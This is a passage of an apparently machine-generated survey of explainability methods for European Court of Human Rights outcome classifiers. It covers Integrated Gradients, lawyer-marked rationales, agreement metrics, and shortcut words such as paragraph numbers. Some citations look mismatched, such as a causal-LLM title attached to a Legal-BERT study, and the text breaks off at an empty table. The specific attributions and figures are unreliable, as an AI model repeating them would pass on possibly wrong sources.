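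The gradient-based methods worked with 100 examples in a prompt when one of them was decisive, so length may be less of a problem than the need to combine evidence. A court classifier might predict a violation only when the text describes an injury, says the applicant was in custody at the time and gives no explanation from the police. The three facts could be in different paragraphs and different chunks. As Bastings and colleagues acknowledge, attribution scores do not reveal interactions between words, so even perfect highlighting of all three facts would not show that the classifier needs them together.

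An analyst can plant evidence of this kind, for example by inventing five facts, putting each in its own paragraph, and labeling a text "violation" whenever it contains at least three. In a text with exactly three, removing any one changes the label, so all three should rank above everything else. In a text with all five, the facts can substitute for one another, like "beaten" and "tortured", so occlusion and IG can disagree without either being wrong. Only the texts with exactly three facts give a fair comparison of the methods. Placing the facts in separate chunks would also test the part of the network that combines the chunks.

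Before scoring any method, the analyst should confirm that the model reaches nearly perfect accuracy on such texts and changes its prediction when one of the three facts is removed. Because the model must be a specially trained copy, the results show how an attribution method works on that type of classifier, not what the court's own classifier relies on. A method that misses three planted facts in the copy is a poor choice for examining the court's classifier. If a method finds them, the next test should use evidence that only tilts the outcome, as the actors' names did, because a country's name or a stock phrase in real court data is more likely to have that kind of effect.

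## Comparing attributions with the passages lawyers mark

Researchers can train a special copy of a court classifier to test whether an attribution method finds planted evidence. Real judgments contain no planted facts, so researchers usually compare the attributions with passages that lawyers have marked as important. This comparison directly measures plausibility. Many researchers also use it to judge whether the model reasons like a lawyer, but that conclusion depends on what the lawyers were marking, how the researchers scored the match, and whether the attributions were faithful.

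### Gold and silver paragraphs

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) provides the main reference data for Strasbourg cases. The dataset contains about 11,000 judgments, each with its facts section divided into numbered paragraphs. A lawyer with experience of the Court annotated 50 of the test cases, which have about 15 to 35 paragraphs each and concern Articles 2 (right to life), 3 (prohibition of torture), 5 (liberty) and 6 (fair trial). Applying these articles depends more on the facts than applying most others. The lawyer read the facts, decided which of the four articles the applicant should have invoked, and marked as "gold" the paragraphs that clearly pointed to those allegations. On average, the lawyer marked 36 per cent of the paragraphs.

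Marking thousands of cases by hand would cost too much, so Chalkidis and colleagues also used a program to label "silver" paragraphs. Judges ruling on an allegation often refer back to the facts with phrases such as "see paragraphs 2 and 4". The program found these references and labeled the cited paragraphs as silver. They make up about 31 per cent of the paragraphs in the test set.

The silver set usually omits some paragraphs the lawyer marked. It also includes some the lawyer considered irrelevant to the allegations, such as a statement that a national court had rejected the applicant's claims. That statement does not support an allegation, but it may well matter to the outcome.

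Both sets are meant to mark the grounds for an allegation, which can differ from the grounds for the Court's finding. A paragraph about bruises supports an allegation of ill-treatment whether or not the Court later finds a violation. The finding may depend on another paragraph, about how promptly prosecutors investigated. A classifier that predicts "no violation" because of the investigation would then rely on a different paragraph from the marked one, for a sound legal reason.

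### Precision@Oracle

Lawyers mark different numbers of paragraphs in different cases, so a fixed cut-off such as the top five would be too strict for some cases and too lenient for others. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore take the k paragraphs that the method ranks highest, where k is the number the lawyer marked in that case, and calculate the share of them that the lawyer also marked. They average this share over all cases and call the result mean R-precision. Santosh and colleagues call it precision@Oracle because k comes from the lawyer's marks, which a user would not have.

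Suppose a case has 25 paragraphs and the lawyer marked 9. If 5 of the method's top 9 paragraphs are among those marked, the score is 5/9, or 56 per cent. A random choice of 9 paragraphs would include 9 × 9/25 = 3.24 marked ones on average and score 36 per cent. The baseline for Precision@Oracle is therefore the share of paragraphs marked, rather than zero.

Chalkidis and colleagues trained models to select about 30 per cent of a case's paragraphs and predict the alleged articles from the selection. On the 50 gold cases, their best model scored 53.6, compared with 35.1 for random selection. Santosh and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and ranked the paragraphs of the same cases with IG. IG scored 39.1 when the classifier predicted the alleged articles, 40.1 for the violated articles, and 41.4 for the violated articles given the allegations, compared with 36.7 for random selection.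 The standard errors were about 3 points, so these results are weak evidence that IG did better than chance.

A rule that simply skips background paragraphs could do as well. Strasbourg judgments tend to open with details such as the applicant's year of birth and place of residence, which support no allegation. If 3 of the 25 paragraphs are of this kind, choosing at random from the rest will score 9/22, or 41 per cent. Comparing IG with simple rules like this, or one that picks the longest paragraphs, would be more informative than comparing it with random selection alone.

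The score also depends on how the analyst turns token scores into paragraph scores. Santosh and colleagues squared the token scores, added them up and divided by the square root of the number of tokens to account for length. This still favors long paragraphs. If every token scores 0.1, a 200-token paragraph gets 0.14 and a 20-token paragraph gets 0.04. Squaring also removes the sign, so a paragraph that counts strongly against predicting a violation can rank as high as one that supports it.

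### Near-zero correlations with the silver paragraphs

In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) used the silver paragraphs to test whether a classifier bases its predictions on grounds similar to the Court's. For each article of the Convention, their LEGAL-BERT model chose between three labels: claimed and violated, claimed but not violated, and not claimed. They ran IG with a padding baseline, summed the token scores in each paragraph, and measured the rank correlation between these sums and the silver labels.

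They also tested Contrastive Explanations, which masks a paragraph and measures the change only in the part of the model's internal representation that separates two chosen labels. The table gives the Spearman correlations, where 0 means no relationship.

| Actual outcome for the article | IG | Contrastive Explanations | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed and violated | −0.003 | 0.088 | −0.016 |
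| Claimed but not violated | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| Not claimed | −0.036 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

The highest possible correlation is below 1 because the silver labels have only two values. If 30 per cent of the paragraphs are silver and a method ranks all of them above the rest, the correlation is about 0.8. IG's correlations are far below that. LEGAL-BERT accepts only short inputs, so Staliūnaitė and colleagues repeated the test with Longformer, a transformer designed for long documents. The IG correlations ranged from −0.028 to 0.010. In a version of the task with only two outcomes, they were 0.015 and 0.041.

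The classifier was poor at identifying articles that were claimed but not violated. Its F1 score for this label was only 17 out of 100, compared with 96 for articles not claimed and 78 for violations. Of the 842 articles claimed but not violated, the model labeled 87 correctly, 580 as not claimed, and 175 as violated. Most attributions for this group therefore explain wrong predictions, and there is little reason to expect them to match the Court's citations. These errors cannot explain the correlation of −0.003 for violations, which the model predicted fairly well.

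The design could also lower the correlation for every label, because the silver paragraphs cover the whole case while each set of IG scores concerns one article. If the Court cites a paragraph only in its discussion of Article 8, a low score for that paragraph still reduces the correlation for the Article 6 prediction. If nobody invoked an article, no paragraph is legally relevant to it, so a good method should produce a correlation near zero.

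The paragraph totals are also signed. If the Court cites one paragraph that favors the applicant and another that favors the government, an accurate method will put them at opposite ends of the ranking, and they will cancel out in the correlation. Ranking paragraphs by the absolute value of their totals would test whether IG gives the cited paragraphs high attribution in either direction. A separate test could check whether each total's sign matches the side the paragraph favors.

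Staliūnaitė and colleagues examined a custody case in which the Court found a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 6. The model correctly predicted "claimed but not violated" for Article 6. IG ranked highest a paragraph about an order that gave the father four hours a week with his daughter, who had seemed pleased to see him. The researchers thought this paragraph favored the father's claim and so pointed away from the predicted outcome. Contrastive Explanations ranked highest a paragraph about a court dismissing the father's request because he had not submitted the required documents, which is also a silver paragraph. Its second-ranked paragraph described the mother's refusal to cooperate, which the researchers read as supporting the claim. Both methods ranked highly facts that matter to the dispute but do not clearly explain the prediction.

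#### Erasing legal concepts

Staliūnaitė and colleagues then tested whether the model relies on legal concepts, without using highlighted text. They used concept erasure, which alters the vectors in the model's last layer so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a given concept in them. If the model relies on that concept, its predictions should get worse. They erased 27 concepts one at a time: 7 types of legal argument, such as parts of the proportionality test, and 20 factors relevant to a fair trial, such as access to a court.

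No erasure made a statistically significant difference to the outcome predictions. Erasing "reasonable time", for example, cut the F1 score for detecting the concept from 0.63 to 0, but the F1 score for violations went from 0.35 to 0.36. In the version with two outcomes, erasing any of the argument types changed the F1 score on the test cases only from 0.76 to 0.75. The largest fall they report is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be substantial if real. But they give only one set of scores without erasure for two different collections of cases, so the fall may partly reflect a difference between the collections.

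They conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. The evidence for this is limited because the detector could not find 11 of the 20 fair-trial factors in the test cases even before erasure (its F1 score was zero). Either the model had not represented these concepts in a form that a linear classifier can read, or there were too few examples to train the detector. The reported accuracies suggest a test set of about 32 cases for these factors, so even a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

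### Faithfulness scores and a lawyer's verdict

Namazov and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking a lawyer to judge the extracted text instead of comparing it with citations. They also built a new dataset because most of the "no violation" labels in one released in 2019 were wrong. They collected judgments up to December 2025, then removed inadmissible and struck-out applications and cases in which the Court had found the same article both violated and not violated. This left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They kept all the cases without a violation and an equal number with one, chosen to have a similar mix of articles and dates.

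LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 score of 0.77 on this balanced set, where guessing would give about 0.5. It scored 0.83 on Article 8 cases and 0.76 on Article 6 cases. The Article 6 cases made up about a third of the data but half of the errors.

They compared IG and other scoring methods with two methods that extract passages:

- MaRC gives each token a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values by gradient descent. It looks for a short selection that preserves the prediction by itself and whose removal weakens the prediction. Each token's weight spreads to its neighbors, which encourages continuous passages.
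- ISR runs seven scoring methods on each case, including IG and random scores. It builds passages of at least five tokens from each and keeps the set whose removal changes the model's output most.

The table shows some of the results. Higher normalized scores are better. The last two columns give the classifier's F1 score on the extracted passages alone, which should be high, and on the rest of the text, which should be low.

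| Method | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | F1, passages only | F1, passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| IG | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

IG did about as well as random selection on both normalized measures. It may have been unfaithful to the classifier, perhaps because its baseline was a zero embedding, which can make IG behave like gradient-times-input on BERT. But the deletion test may also be at fault. Removing random passages cut the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.54, close to guessing, which left little room for a larger drop even if IG had chosen better passages.

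MaRC's high scores are also less impressive than they look, because MaRC searches for passages that are sufficient and comprehensive, the two properties the normalized scores measure. ISR selects passages by the effect of removing them, which is probably why it did well on comprehensiveness but barely better than chance on sufficiency.

The methods also extract different amounts of text. To control for this, Namazov and colleagues used remove-and-retrain, which masks the same share of tokens for every method. Attention did best. ISR did better than MaRC, reversing their order on the normalized scores, so MaRC's lead depends on the test. With IG, performance dropped sharply and then jumped. This ranking comes from retrained classifiers, so it may differ from one based on the original classifier.

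#### Ten cases and two experts

For the legal evaluation, one expert marked the passages that supported the outcome in ten cases, five on Article 6 and five on Article 8. The Court had found a violation in all ten. A second expert then read only the extracted passages, taking the sets from the first expert, MaRC and ISR in turn, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred.

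MaRC's passages failed on both questions in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed on both in nine. The first expert's passages did far better on sufficiency, although they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's.

The second expert mainly complained that the passages made no sense. Many were strings of dates, nouns without verbs, or clauses that stopped just before the important word. In one property case, ISR's passages included "the city . 6 . on an" and "000 . 8 . on 28". The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them. The second expert would have rejected a passage that showed only the middle of the right sentence, so the verdict partly reflects where the methods cut the text.

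Repeating the comparison with every passage extended to its full sentence or paragraph would distinguish poorly chosen passages from those that only start or end in the wrong place. It would also be fairer, because the machine-extracted text was in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, so the second expert could probably tell which passages came from a person.

With only ten cases, a failure rate of seven in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 93 per cent, and the difference between seven and nine could easily be due to chance. Because every case ended in a violation, the evaluation does not test how well the methods explain predictions of "no violation". The second expert did not judge IG's passages separately, so their verdict does not apply directly to IG.

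The sample was small because of cost. Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the second expert. They used Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, which are now old models. The best chance-corrected agreement on sufficiency was 0.40, where 1 is perfect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

### How far lawyers agree with each other

A method cannot match every lawyer if the lawyers mark different passages. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) measured this disagreement by asking two experts in human rights law to mark the same 40 cases. The experts knew which articles the applicant had invoked but not the outcome. For each of the 76 pairs of a case and an article, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction.

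Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most words are unmarked. Suppose that two experts mark 180 and 140 words of a 1,000-word text, with 60 words in common. They agree on 80 per cent of the words, including 740 that neither marked, but they would be expected to agree on 73 per cent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.26.

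The actual average agreement was 0.24, with values from −0.03 to 0.56. It was 0.09 for secondary allegations that the Court's database omits, compared with 0.28 for the rest. The experts also agreed less on cases with more paragraphs. Agreement was 0.15 for Article 6 and 0.26 for other articles. The experts explained that Article 6 contains several rights and that they did not know which one the applicant had invoked. Clearer instructions might therefore remove some of the disagreement, but some of it probably reflects real differences in legal judgment.

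Xu and colleagues then used IG to explain six classifiers, labeled each word as marked or unmarked based on its score, and compared these labels with each expert's markings. Kappa was about 0.12 for one expert and 0.09 to 0.10 for the other, less than half the kappa between the two experts. Disagreement among lawyers makes a kappa near 1 unrealistic, but it probably does not fully explain why the values were so low.

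Classifiers that also read the text of the relevant article had a micro-F1 score of about 74, compared with 66 for those that read only the facts, but their attributions matched the experts' passages no better. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024), which used occlusion instead of IG, similarly found that one change to the training consistently improved prediction but not the match with experts. The lawyers in that study labeled passages as supporting the judgment, opposing it or neutral, so the comparison could take the direction of each score into account.

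When several experts have marked a case, keeping their markings separate is better than merging them. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) compares the model with each expert separately on 56 Indian cases, each marked by five legal experts. An analyst can then check whether the model differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. Merging the markings would prevent this check, and keeping only the words that all the experts chose would discard any factor on which lawyers reasonably disagree.

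### Separating the explanations for low agreement

When IG and a lawyer highlight different paragraphs, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same case. The classifier may rely on evidence that the lawyer would reject. IG may misidentify the evidence the classifier relies on. The lawyer may have left out relevant paragraphs, or marked the grounds for an allegation when the classifier was predicting an outcome. Finally, a different lawyer might have marked the paragraphs that IG highlighted.

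Some evidence supports the first explanation. When Santosh and colleagues trained a classifier not to use several known shortcuts, its precision@Oracle for violated articles rose from 40.1 to 46.0. They used the same cases, the same markings and IG both times, so neither the lawyer nor the choice of attribution method can explain the change. More than half of the top-ranked paragraphs were still unmarked.

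For a particular classifier, an analyst can compare the paragraphs that only IG ranked highly with those that only the lawyers marked. Removing each group separately and recording the change in the logit gives four possible results:

| Removing paragraphs that only IG chose | Removing paragraphs that only the lawyers chose | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large change | Little change | IG is right about the classifier, which relies on paragraphs the lawyers did not mark |
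| Little change | Large change | IG missed evidence that the classifier relies on |
| Large change | Large change | The classifier relies on both groups, so IG found only part of its evidence |
| Little change | Little change | The classifier relies on paragraphs that both chose, on duplicated facts, or on something spread through the text, such as its length |

As in any deletion test, the analyst should compare each change with the effect of removing random paragraphs of the same length. This comparison is especially important for a classifier as fragile as the one Namazov and colleagues tested.

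If the classifier does rely on paragraphs that the lawyers left unmarked, the analyst still needs to find out whether those paragraphs are legally relevant. One way is to mix them with random paragraphs from the same cases and have several other lawyers judge them all, without telling the lawyers how each was chosen. If most of the lawyers call the unmarked paragraphs relevant to the finding, the original marking was incomplete. If the lawyers disagree, the marking reflects one view among several. If they reject the unmarked paragraphs as often as the random ones, the classifier probably relies on something legally irrelevant.

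Editing a fact is a more direct test because it leaves no gap in the text. In *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, lawyers took 500 test cases and changed one decisive fact in each, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should also change. The study then counted how often the model's prediction changed as it should.

For a Strasbourg case, a lawyer could change "the police gave no explanation for the injury" to "a doctor traced the injury to an earlier fall". If the logit for "violation" drops sharply but IG had ranked the paragraph containing that sentence near the bottom, IG missed something important to the classifier. If the logit hardly moves, either the classifier was not using the fact in this case or another passage supplied the same information. To distinguish between these, the lawyer should change every mention of the fact.

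For this test, lawyers only have to agree that one particular change should alter the outcome, which is easier than agreeing on a complete list of relevant paragraphs. But the test covers only the facts they think of changing, so it cannot reveal an unexpected shortcut.

### Why high agreement would not establish legal reasoning

Even if IG reached a precision@Oracle of 90, the classifier might still be using the marked paragraphs in a way no lawyer would accept. A paragraph about a beating in custody may also contain the name of the country, the word "police" and a reference to a medical examination, and it will get a high score if the classifier relies on any of these. Chalkidis and colleagues saw signs of this in their models, which treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for an allegation of torture even without concrete evidence of ill-treatment.

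Scoring single words makes such mistakes easier to see but does not remove the problem, because a word such as "handcuffed" can still be a proxy for a type of complaint. Similarly, Xu and colleagues argue that two experts who mark the same words may have different reasons for doing so.

Lawyers can even mark the same facts and predict opposite outcomes. Xu and colleagues report that their experts agreed more on which words to mark when they disagreed about the outcome, with a kappa of 0.34 compared with 0.23 when they agreed. But their description of how they coded this variable implies the reverse, so the result is uncertain. A lawyer and a classifier could also rely on the same passage and reach different conclusions, so a match in location is weak evidence that they reason the same way.

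Matching the gold and silver paragraphs is especially weak evidence because they mark allegations. A classifier that recognizes only the topic of torture could find most of the paragraphs about it and match the lawyer well, without having learned anything about when the Court finds a violation. To test for more than topic, an analyst could compare cases that involve the same article but had different outcomes, and check whether the classifier's scores change with the facts that lawyers say distinguish them.

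Highlighted facts also leave out a large part of legal argument. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* that there is no generally accepted legal theory of how individual words or sentences affect an outcome. Lawyers often reason from precedent, comparing the case with earlier ones and arguing that the court should follow or distinguish them.

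Valvoda and Cotterell therefore estimated how much each training case influenced a model's prediction for a new case, and compared these estimates with the precedents that the judges had cited. The highest rank correlation was 0.18, and models with better F1 scores did not necessarily match the judges better. The influence scores estimate, without retraining the model, how its prediction would change if one case had slightly more weight in training. A low correlation could again come from the model, from errors in the estimates, or from the choice of reference, since a judge usually cites only some of the precedents that apply.

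## Finding words that predict outcomes but have no legal bearing

A lawyer who edits the facts of a case can test only the changes they think of, so finding unexpected shortcuts takes a different kind of search. Santosh and colleagues searched Strasbourg cases in detail for words and patterns that predicted outcomes but had no legal bearing, then trained new classifiers to discard them.

### Paragraph numbers that gave away the outcome

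Task J, predicting whether the Court found any violation, uses the 2019 dataset, in which most "no violation" labels are misleading. The training set has 3,551 "violation" cases and 3,549 "no violation" cases, 2,608 of which are inadmissible applications.

A full judgment gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer in a procedure section before the facts. The dataset contains only the facts section, so it omits these details for full judgments. In an inadmissible case, the facts section itself almost always opens with them, in a set formula. As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68 per cent of "no violation" cases but only 17 per cent of "violation" cases.

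The paragraph numbers differed too. The Court numbers paragraphs continuously, so the facts start at 6 after a procedure section of five paragraphs. The first number in the text averaged 6.1 in "violation" cases and 1.8 in "no violation" cases. A classifier could get many cases right from this number alone.

When Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, their classifier's macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2. Random guessing would score about 50 if the two outcomes were equally common. A new classifier trained on texts without the numbers scored 82.7, so the first classifier depended on the numbers even though the task did not require them.

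The drop may exaggerate this dependence. Some inadmissible cases are too short to contain paragraph numbers, so the first classifier may have learned to associate missing numbers with "no violation". Renumbering the paragraphs, for example by starting the facts of an admissible case at 1, would be a cleaner test.

Inserting "represented" into the facts of cases that ended in a violation also flipped predictions, although the paper does not report how often. One passage in the paper links the word to the positive class, but the counts and the flipped predictions both link it to "no violation". Namazov and colleagues' corrected dataset leaves out inadmissible applications, the main source of both signals.

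### Searching with simple models

Santosh and colleagues found the paragraph numbers by comparing the two classes of cases with the help of an expert on the Court. To find suspicious words, they trained decision trees, which sort texts by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "represented" appears. Each tree was at most three questions deep, so it used only a few words. They listed those words, deleted them from the data and trained another tree, then repeated the process. The first tree for Task J performed almost as well as the BERT models, and performance fell steeply after the fifth round.

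*Investigating the State-of-the-Art Performance and Explainability of Legal Judgment Prediction* (Bhambhoria, Dahan and Zhu, 2021) also found that a simple method, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, performed about as well as the transformer Longformer. The paper attributed Longformer's improvement over earlier models to spurious correlations.

Trees can also pick up rare words that happen to occur in a few cases with the same outcome. To filter these out, Santosh and colleagues calculated the local mutual information (LMI) between each word t and label y:

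LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log(p(t | y) / p(t))

The logarithm shows how much more common the word is under that label than overall, and p(t, y) gives more weight to frequent words. To simplify the example, we count cases instead of occurrences. "Represented" appears in 68 per cent of "no violation" cases and 42.5 per cent of all cases, so its LMI is 0.34 × ln(0.68/0.425) = 0.16. A surname that appears in three "no violation" cases and nowhere else has a higher logarithm (0.69 compared with 0.47) but an LMI of only 0.0003.

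The expert then separated the legally relevant words from the spurious ones, counting a word as relevant if it could be used in legal reasoning by itself. The spurious words for Task J were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph", several of which fit the standard wording at the start of inadmissible cases.

Some choices for the other tasks are more debatable. The list for Task A, predicting which articles the Court found violated, includes "arrested", "detained" and "investigation". Detention is central to Article 5, and a failure to investigate can decide a complaint of ill-treatment. A classifier that discards these words may therefore lose facts that a judge would consider. Only one expert made the list, and another might have chosen different words.

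An analyst can also compare LMI with IG directly. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) did this for BERT classifiers that judge how two texts are related. The paper took the 5 per cent of words with the highest LMI, many of them function words, negations and numbers. The word IG scored highest was among these in 25 per cent of the examples in one dataset and 11 per cent in another. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison with random words, because common words make up much more than 5 per cent of any text. The paper also applied IG to BERT's output vectors, which already mix information from several words.

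### What the IG scores added

Santosh and colleagues examined IG scores for the classifier they had trained without paragraph numbers. High scores fell on a few scattered words, many of which the decision trees had also used. This suggests that the network relied on some of the same words.

Words at the start of sentences also scored highly. Santosh and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier was counting sentences, which would have helped it predict the outcome because "violation" cases averaged 55 sentences and "no violation" cases 35. But attribution methods can favor certain positions even in models trained on random labels, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of counting. An analyst could test the idea by splitting long sentences in two, without changing the facts, and checking whether the logit for "violation" rises.

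IG did not find these shortcuts by itself, which is consistent with experiments on images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to every X-ray from one age group. Attribution methods, including IG, could reveal that a network relied on the tag if the analyst already suspected the tag and examined images containing it. They worked less well when the shortcut was a blurred background, and sometimes suggested that a network relied on a shortcut it did not use.

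When the images did not contain the shortcut, the attributions could not reliably distinguish networks that relied on it from normal ones. Adebayo and colleagues also tested three other explanation methods in a study with 200 people. None helped participants detect a shortcut unless the researchers had told them what to look for. IG has a similar limitation with court cases. It scores only the words in the text, so its scores for a case without "represented" cannot show that inserting the word would flip the prediction.

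### Training a classifier to discard the signals

Santosh and colleagues next used adversarial training to make the classifier discard three signals: the state that the applicant had complained about, the length of the text and the spurious words. Their network has a feature extractor F, which turns a case into a vector, and a classifier C, which predicts the outcome from that vector. They added discriminators, small networks that learn to recover the unwanted signals from the same vector. Each discriminator D_k minimizes its own error, while F and C minimize

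L(C(F(x)), y) − Σ_k λ_k L(D_k(F(x)), y_k)

Here L is the prediction error, y is the outcome, y_k is the value of signal k, and λ_k sets how strongly training penalizes that signal. Because of the minus sign, F improves this total by producing vectors that predict the outcome well but the unwanted signals badly. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between F and each discriminator passes the vector forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradients on the way back. So if a change to F would help a discriminator identify the state, training pushes F in the opposite direction.

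The final classifier scored 81.5 on Task J with all three types of discriminator and 82.7 without them. On Task A|B, which supplies the allegations and asks which articles the Court found violated, the discriminators raised micro-F1 from 77.2 to 78.7. Discarding these signals therefore had little effect on performance.

A discriminator can fail to detect a signal that is still in the vector. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used the same technique on vectors that represented tweets. In one test, the discriminator's accuracy at identifying the writer's race, which had been labelled partly from dialect, fell to 49 per cent, no better than chance. A new classifier trained on the finished vectors reached 56 per cent on the same tweets and 60 per cent on new ones. The main classifier may not use the remaining signal, but the outcome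 and agreement scores that Santosh and colleagues report are not enough to show that it doesn't.

Adversarial training also may not make a classifier equally accurate for different groups. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) compared several training methods, including adversarial removal, on four legal datasets. One contained Strasbourg cases, grouped by attributes such as whether the state was in Central or Eastern Europe. No method consistently reduced the differences in performance between groups.

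### Agreement with experts before and after

Santosh and colleagues used IG to measure whether the changes had brought the classifiers closer to expert judgment. The table shows precision@Oracle, the share of top-ranked paragraphs that an expert also marked. Task B is predicting which articles the applicant alleged.

| Classifier | Task J, test cases | Task B | Task A | Task A\|B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
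| Random selection | 28.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Original | 29.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| Trained without paragraph numbers | 31.5 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Also trained with all discriminators | 34.5 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 44.9 |
| p-value for the last step | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.071 |

The p-values come from comparing the final classifier with the one trained without paragraph numbers, so they do not apply to the whole gain over the original. The standard errors were about 3 points, as large as most of the gains from the discriminators. But the two classifiers ranked paragraphs in the same cases, and the test compared them case by case, so it could detect smaller differences.

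For Task J, the gain on a separate set of validation cases had a p-value of 0.164. A strict correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01, and only Task A meets that threshold. All the gains are in the same direction, but three of the columns use the same 50 cases and the same marked paragraphs, so their results are not independent.

The expert also rated IG highlighting from the last two classifiers for 40 cases, in random order, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating for whether the highlighted words were enough to reach the prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.55. The average for avoiding irrelevant words rose from 0.48 to 0.63. These gains are modest, and the paper gives no margin of error. The same expert had chosen the spurious words, so highlighting with fewer of them would naturally get a better rating.

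### A change in the classifier or in the spread of its scores

The final classifier's IG scores covered longer continuous passages, while the earlier classifier's were concentrated on scattered words. Santosh and colleagues squared the token scores before adding them up, so this difference could have raised the agreement scores even if each paragraph's total attribution had stayed the same.

Suppose two paragraphs have 100 tokens each. In a background paragraph, one token scores 1.0 and the rest score zero. In a paragraph about ill-treatment, every token scores 0.02, for a total of 2.0. Each paragraph's score is the sum of its squared token scores divided by the square root of 100, which gives 0.1 for the background paragraph and 0.004 for the ill-treatment paragraph. If the background paragraph's total of 1.0 were spread evenly over its tokens, its paragraph score would fall to 0.001 and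 the ill-treatment paragraph would rank first.

IG depends only on the function a network computes, so different exact scores for the same text and baseline show that the two classifiers differ, but not that the final classifier relies more on the paragraphs experts marked. To test that, an analyst could rank the paragraphs by their plain totals and see whether the gain remains. A more direct test would replace the marked paragraphs with neutral ones and compare how much each classifier's logit changes. Inserting "represented" into the same cases for both classifiers would also test, without IG, whether the training had removed that shortcut.

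### When 5 per cent of the words seem to be enough

In the 2024 conference paper *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that Legal-BERT kept 92 per cent of its performance on Strasbourg cases when they gave it only 5 per cent of the words in each case. Most of what they kept was punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". In one case, masking a single opening bracket switched the prediction between no violation and violations of six articles.

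They chose the words by occlusion, using the score for the correct label instead of the predicted one. This inflates the result, because when Legal-BERT gets a case wrong, keeping only the words that support the correct label may turn the error into a correct prediction. Choosing the words that support Legal-BERT's own prediction would avoid this.

The large number of function words among the selected words is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a random 5 per cent of any English text contains many of them. Chen and colleagues found that the selected words had nearly the same frequency distribution as the training data, and concluded that the model had learned a bias in the data. But randomly selected words would have a similar distribution. A better measure would compare how often the method selects "the" with the word's share of the text.

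The bracket example is also unusual. In the paper's tests on Task A, masking a punctuation mark left 99.8 per cent of Legal-BERT's predictions unchanged. The model may still use punctuation, but its predictions rarely depend on a single mark.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that image classifiers can also make confident predictions when 95 per cent of an image is masked and the remaining fragments mean nothing to people. Such fragments can be enough for a prediction even if the classifier could make the same prediction without them.

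### How tokenization affects the search

Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, applied IG to four BERT-type models on two American legal tasks. One task was to recognize sentences that overrule earlier law, and the other was to choose which of five statements described the ruling in a cited case. One model was trained only on general text, and the other three partly or entirely on legal text.

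The tokenizer determines which units can appear on a list of suspicious words. BERT's tokenizer splits "appellant" into two pieces, "malpractice" into four and "circumstantial" into five, so an analyst who ranks pieces by score may get a list of fragments. One legal model's vocabulary lacks most punctuation marks, so its tokenizer replaces them with a single "unknown" token. That model has no separate embedding for an opening bracket, so it could not learn a shortcut specific to brackets.

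Training on legal text seems to have improved performance more than changing the tokenizer did. On the five-choice task, general BERT had an F1 score of 0.62, a legal model with the same tokenizer scored 0.68, and a legal model with its own vocabulary scored 0.69. This seems to conflict with Belew's conclusion that tokenization accounts for most of the differences in the models' behavior.

Most tokens in the five-choice task had IG scores close to zero, and the scores for correct answers often added up to a negative number. Belew used only a zero baseline and left finding a better one to future work. The task format may also explain the negative totals. The models compute a logit for each of the five answers separately and choose the answer with the highest. If the correct answer's logit goes from 0 at the baseline to −1, while the other four go to −4, the model chooses correctly even though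 the IG scores for that answer add up to −1. Applying IG to the difference between the logits of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer would show which words decided the choice.

### Confirming a suspicious word

Once an analyst has a list of suspicious words, changing the input or the training data can show how they affect the classifier. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, did this with claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their classifier was linear and used 5,000 three-word phrases, so they could read the weight of each phrase directly. A language model flagged 200 phrases that might reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". They then ran three tests, scored by macro-F1:

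| Test | Score |
|---|---|
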